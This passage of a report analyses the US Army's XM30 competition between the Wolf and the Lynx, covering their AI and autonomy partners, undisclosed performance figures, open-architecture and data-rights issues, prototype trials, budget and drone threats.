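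Some of General Dynamics Land Systems' other partnerships may not involve the Wolf. The company also named Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources, in an announcement covering all its combat vehicles, but Palantir is not on the XM30 list. On 7 October 2026 the company announced an agreement with Primordial Labs to let soldiers control ground combat vehicles in ordinary language. That resembles the voice assistants the Army asked for in 2025, but the announcement was about ground combat vehicles in general.

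| | Wolf | Lynx |
|---|---|---|
| Sights | Supplier not public | L3Harris |
| Computing | Parry Labs is a partner | L3Harris processors |
| Crew display | No public description | Touchscreen with Anduril's Common Tactical Picture |
| Target recognition | No public description | Raytheon claims a "virtual crew member" |
| Self-driving | Applied Intuition is a partner, role not public | "Advanced autonomy", not explained |
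| Loitering munition | Switchblade 300 | Coyote |

The blanks in the Wolf's column don't mean that the vehicle lacks these features, since General Dynamics may just advertise less. General Dynamics Land Systems' promotional page for the Wolf, *The Next Chapter Starts Here*, describes digital design and open architecture but not how the vehicle finds a target or steers.

The best-known advocate for the Wolf is Geoffrey Norman, who set out the Army's request for AI in 2022 and is now the company's director of US strategy and growth. He still directed the Army's requirements team when the service chose General Dynamics as a finalist in June 2023, and the U.S. Army quoted him in its announcement. His knowledge of what the Army wants presumably helps his new employer. There appears to be no public allegation that his move broke any rule, but he now speaks about the XM30 on behalf of a company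 competing to build it. In August General Dynamics Land Systems (2026) quoted him calling the Wolf "the most technologically advanced combat vehicle ever assembled", without comparing it to any other vehicle.

### Drone defences

Breaking Defense describes the Wolf's Switchblade 300 and the Lynx's Coyote as counter-drone equipment, while Trevithick describes both as loitering munitions. Soldiers normally use the Switchblade 300 against people and light vehicles on the ground. Raytheon makes versions of the Coyote that intercept drones, but the Lynx would need sensors and fire control to aim them.

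The Army says the XM30 will have an active protection system against anti-tank weapons. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask how the Army plans to protect the vehicle from air attack as well. The contract for drone-detection software suggests that the programme office is working on at least the first step, detecting drones.

### What neither company has disclosed

Neither company has published how many targets its software finds, how often it raises a false alarm, or how far away it can recognise a vehicle. They also haven't said whether the gun turns automatically towards a target the crew selects, as it did on ATLAS. On navigation, they haven't said whether their vehicles use lidar, how they track their position without satellites, or how often the driver has to take over.

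Besides military secrecy, the companies have a competitive reason to withhold figures, since publishing one would give their rival for the contract a target to beat. Shephard's *XM30 competitors keep their cards close as US Army decision approaches* (2026) described the mood at the Army association's conference in October, where General Dynamics brought a one-eighth scale model of the Wolf. In *General Dynamics showcases Wolf XM30, new counter-drone systems at AUSA* (Oliverio, 2026), Scott Taylor, a director at the company, said the Wolf had more capacity for additions than the Bradley.

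### Can the Army replace the AI later?

The Army could buy the better vehicle even if its AI is mediocre, provided it can install better software afterwards. The open architecture is meant to allow this. Both vehicles use the Ground Combat Systems Common Infrastructure Architecture, a standard for how the parts of a vehicle connect and exchange data. The Army wants to own the standard so that no supplier can change it or charge others to use it.

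For example, the standard could define the message that target-recognition software sends to the rest of the vehicle as a list of boxes, each with a label, a score and the time of the image. The tracker and the crew's screen would work with this list no matter which company's software produced it. The Army could then install a different program, as long as it accepted the same images and sent the same kind of list.

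Brett Denison, who manages Anduril's work on the vehicle, told Team Lynx that new features used to arrive only with the next major upgrade, years later. Paul Moote, American Rheinmetall's chief technology officer, said that software updates could add new sensors and targeting systems "from any vendor". That is plausible for targeting software, but a new sensor also needs a mount, cables, power and a clear view past the rest of the turret.

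A lack of legal rights could prevent a replacement even if the connections fit. Owning the standard doesn't give the Army the program behind it, the numbers inside the trained network, or the labelled images that engineers used to train it. Without the images, a new supplier might have to spend months collecting its own. The Army also needs the right to copy the vehicle's camera recordings and give them to a competitor of the company that built the cameras. The XM30 contracts' terms on these points do not appear to be public. The Army evidently considers the issue important, because its February 2026 inquiry about combat vehicles asked for a "clear data rights strategy" (Mazzola, 2026, *Army Contracting Command-Detroit Arsenal released a Request for Information*).

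Computing power is another limit. Suppose six cameras each send ten images a second to a processor that needs 10 milliseconds per image. The processor would be busy for 600 milliseconds of every second. A better network that needs 20 milliseconds per image would take 1,200 milliseconds, so the processor would fall behind. Engineers could halve the number of images, shrink the network or install a faster processor. A faster processor would use more electricity and give off more heat, which matters most when the crew is keeping watch on battery power with the engine off. Both companies advertise plenty of computing power, but neither has said how much of it is spare.

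Then the Army has to test the new software. A program can send correctly formatted messages and still disrupt the rest of the system. If its target boxes arrive 0.3 seconds later than the old program's, and fire control doesn't allow for the delay, the gun will aim 3 metres behind a target crossing at 10 metres a second. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Four recognition programs, three sights and two trackers would make 24 possible sets to test. The Army will probably have to approve a few sets and forbid the rest, which is safer but gives up some of the freedom open architecture is supposed to provide.

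Crews would need retraining too. Soldiers who have learned that the old software confuses sheds with trucks won't know what the new version gets wrong.

### From the unsigned approval to the first deliveries

Both companies finished their preliminary designs in August 2024. The Army had until 31 March 2025 to decide on Milestone B, the formal approval to start full engineering development, but missed the deadline. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the delay would allow a more complete review of both designs. The designs passed that review in early June, and European Security & Defence reported that soldiers' feedback had changed some parts of them.

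Army officials approved Milestone B at a closed meeting that month, but Gen. Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, and Dan Driscoll, then its secretary, chose not to sign the document that would have made the decision final. Breaking Defense's *Is the Army about to shake up its Bradley replacement, XM30?* reported this in February 2026. A spokesman said the Army would not "rubber-stamp" a process that was too slow or tied it to one design.

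On 19 February 2026 the Army also asked industry for ideas on building ground combat vehicles quickly, with replies due a month later. It was interested in tracked vehicles weighing 40 to 80 tons, and might want ten prototypes that year and production of up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The request did not name the XM30, but the XM30's weight of about 55 tons falls within that range, and three people with knowledge of the programme told Breaking Defense that the Army might be looking for an alternative. One of them, a former defence official, suggested South Korea's Redback, the Swedish-designed CV90 and Poland's Borsuk as options.

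The request was probably more than a simple search for another XM30, because a factory working at that production rate could replace all of the Army's roughly 2,500 Bradleys in a year. The Army may have wanted to find out how fast industry could build vehicles in a major war. It may also have wanted to pressure its two contractors, as John Ferrari, a retired major general, suggested. One former official said the XM30's production cost had worried the Army for some time.

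Jim Schirmer of American Rheinmetall replied that no existing vehicle met all of the Army's requirements. He had an interest in saying so, but one former official estimated that the Army would have needed at least a year to run another competition, and the prototypes were only months away. In March the Army's acquisition chief said the programme was still on track, with prototypes due in July and a choice early in 2027, according to Defense One's *Bradley replacement is still on track, says Army acquisitions boss* (2026).

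The first deliveries came slightly later than that. General Dynamics had told Shephard that it would hand over two Wolfs on 26 July. In August Norman said the first prototypes had gone to the company's site in Lima, Ohio, for the government to accept. The first Wolf reached the Army at Aberdeen Proving Ground on 21 August, and the company said the delivery was on time. American Rheinmetall delivered its first Lynx on 1 September.

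By then, both leaders who had left Milestone B unsigned were gone or leaving. George had retired in April, and Driscoll reportedly resigned on 31 August. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in October that their successors could want a different vehicle.

The missing signatures also changed how the Army manages the programme. It had planned to move the XM30 from a rapid-prototyping pathway to the slower pathway for major purchases after Milestone B. It now plans to use the rapid-prototyping pathway again, which Army officials say reduces cost and delay. This gives the Army more freedom to change the design after soldiers have tried it. But Milestone B normally sets a baseline for cost, schedule and performance, and without one Congress will find it harder to tell whether the programme is falling behind.

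### Trials at Aberdeen, Fort Hood and the National Training Center

Each company is due to supply eight prototypes, according to Defense Daily's *American Rheinmetall, GD Deliver Initial XM30 Prototypes To Army*. General Dynamics planned to send one to Aberdeen, Maryland, and seven to Fort Hood, Texas. American Rheinmetall's first Lynx went straight into government testing, and Army Technology reported that seven more would follow later in 2026 for soldiers to train on.

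Engineers and professional testers run the Aberdeen trials, starting with safety. They can repeat the same drive or shot many times under measured conditions, so these trials are the most likely to give the Army precise figures on the AI. The results will show less about how a tired crew uses it.

The 1st Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division gets the vehicles for several months of training at Fort Hood. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army sends next-gen Abrams prototype to Fort Hood this fall* (2026) reports that only two platoons in the brigade of about 3,400 soldiers will have XM30s, one with each design. A third platoon will have the M1E3 tank. *The Lynx XM30 is making its case* (Ceder, 2026) reported that soldiers were operating the Lynx by 13 October.

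The brigade is then due to take all three vehicles to the National Training Center, the Army's desert exercise ground in California, around March 2027. Its soldiers will fight mock battles there against a unit that plays the enemy full-time. They will give engineers feedback for "minor adjustments", and the Army Test and Evaluation Command will work with the division to monitor the soldiers' assessments.

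Tegler reported on 12 October that the Army had changed its test plans that autumn. Aberdeen and Fort Hood both had prototypes at the time. On 15 October, the Congressional Research Service still expected the trials in California to run through March. No later change to that schedule appears to be public.

These trials are much closer to combat than anything the Army has tried with the XM30, but they are a weak way to compare the two vehicles. Suppose the platoon with the Lynx finds 40 of 50 enemy vehicles and the platoon with the Wolf finds 34. The Lynx might have better software, or its platoon might have better gunners or an easier route. The Army could separate some of these causes if the platoons swapped vehicles halfway through, but it doesn't appear to have said whether they will.

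The desert is also only one kind of terrain. In *Army’s premier armored division to put new tank, infantry combat vehicle* (2026), DefenseScoop asked the division's commander, Maj. Gen. Thomas Feltey, how his soldiers would avoid preparing for a single type of war. He replied that they could fight anywhere, because small units can break off with their own mix of vehicles and specialists. That may be true of the soldiers, but the recognition software would still need testing on other terrain.

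### Will anyone test the AI separately?

The published plans do not include a separate test of target recognition or waypoint navigation. Feltey described soldiers "shooting, moving and communicating", which tests the whole vehicle. A platoon could do well because of its bigger gun, or badly because of a faulty transmission, regardless of how well the software worked. The Army may have a detailed AI test in plans it has not released, and Aberdeen would be the natural place for it.

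The National Training Center would also suit such a test because it already tracks where vehicles are during exercises. Testers could compare those positions with the software's alerts and count the targets it missed. They could also record the camera images and run several versions of the software on them afterwards. If engineers update the software between Fort Hood and California, this would show whether any improvement came from the new version or from the soldiers' extra practice.

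Government auditors and testers have said little in public about the XM30's AI. *XM30 milestone B decision pushed to the summer, halting IG audit* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general had begun auditing the programme, but that the missed deadline in March 2025 inadvertently ended the audit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, covered the XM30 in a June 2025 report. *U.S. Army plans initial production of new XM30 infantry fighting vehicle* (Army Recognition, 2025) relays dates from that report, including first production planned for late 2027, but no finding about AI.

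The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is changing how it tests software. In its *2025 Annual Report*, the office says it wants to use data from a programme's whole life, including contractors' own tests and early software releases, and to work with industry to build diagnostics into software-heavy systems. On an XM30, diagnostics could record every alert and how the crew responded. But the plan is for all military programmes and includes no commitment to measure the XM30's false alarms. Using contractors' data is also risky because a company can choose test conditions that suit its software.

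### The choice in 2027 and the money

The Army expects to choose one company in late spring or June 2027, after the trials in California. Brig. Gen. Troy Denomy, who runs the Army's manoeuvre programmes, told Breaking Defense in August that if there was no clear winner, "it may be worth not selecting at that point". He wants to keep both companies in the competition as long as possible, but said this meant "kind of paying double".

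A delay would have advantages for the AI. Software can improve a lot in a few months, and each company has more reason to fix faults while it could still lose the competition. The Army would also have time to repeat the trials in a forest or a town. But soldiers would wait longer for a vehicle the Army says it needs urgently, and two half-funded designs might both improve more slowly than one fully funded design.

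For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Army requested $547 million to buy 19 vehicles. That is about $28.8 million each, which is not a reliable price for the finished XM30 because first purchases often include costs that later vehicles won't have. The Army called the vehicles prototypes for evaluation and said the companies' performance in testing would decide who got the orders. In fiscal 2026 it bought no vehicles and spent only research money on the programme, about $386.4 million according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army launches XM30 IFV procurement* (2026). The Army declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about the fiscal 2027 request.

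Trevithick reports that the budget documents show plans for at least 108 XM30s through fiscal 2031. That would replace fewer than one in twenty of the Army's Bradleys. Unless production speeds up sharply, most armoured infantry would still use Bradleys, with their crew of three, well into the 2030s, so the Army would have time to correct the AI before most units depend on it.

### Have drones made these vehicles too vulnerable?

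The Army asked for the XM30 in July 2022, before small explosive drones became the main danger to armoured vehicles in Ukraine. Critics argue that drones, loitering munitions and guided missiles may have made such vehicles obsolete. A drone that costs a few thousand dollars can disable a vehicle worth millions. Trevithick cites a *New York Times* report from August 2026 that tanks in Ukraine were increasingly sidelined, mainly because of drones. Crews on both sides have covered their vehicles with cages and spikes for protection.

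Feltey gave the Army's reply to reporters in spring 2026. In Axios' *1st Cavalry gets new armor* (2026), he pointed out that the war had caused more than a million infantry casualties, but "nobody's saying infantry is obsolete just yet". He argued that an army still has to "break into no-man's land" to win, and Russia and Ukraine have been stuck because neither can. He plans for engineers, air defence, infantry and armoured vehicles to cross it together and protect one another. He also expected the new vehicles to halve the division's supply needs, which would leave fewer fuel trucks for drones to attack.

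The comparison with infantry is a good answer to the word "obsolete", since heavy losses alone don't make something useless, but it is a weaker argument for buying the XM30. An army can't do without infantry, but it could carry them in something cheaper or send robots across first. Feltey's case depends on the vehicle getting across with acceptable losses, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

Even a good defence can fail against large numbers of drones. If a system stops 90 per cent of drones and ten attack one after another, the chance of stopping all ten is only about 35 per cent, assuming each attempt is independent. At 99 per cent, it rises to about 90 per cent. A vehicle may survive a hit, but these odds are why the XM30 would need help from the rest of the formation.

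AI could help the crew notice drones sooner, but cages like those used in Ukraine could block the cameras that both the AI and a crew under armour rely on. Feltey told DefenseScoop that his soldiers also have to "detect beyond line of sight". Target recognition on the XM30's cameras can't find a drone team behind a hill, so the vehicle will need targets from other units' drones and sensors, and a radio link that still works when the enemy jams it.
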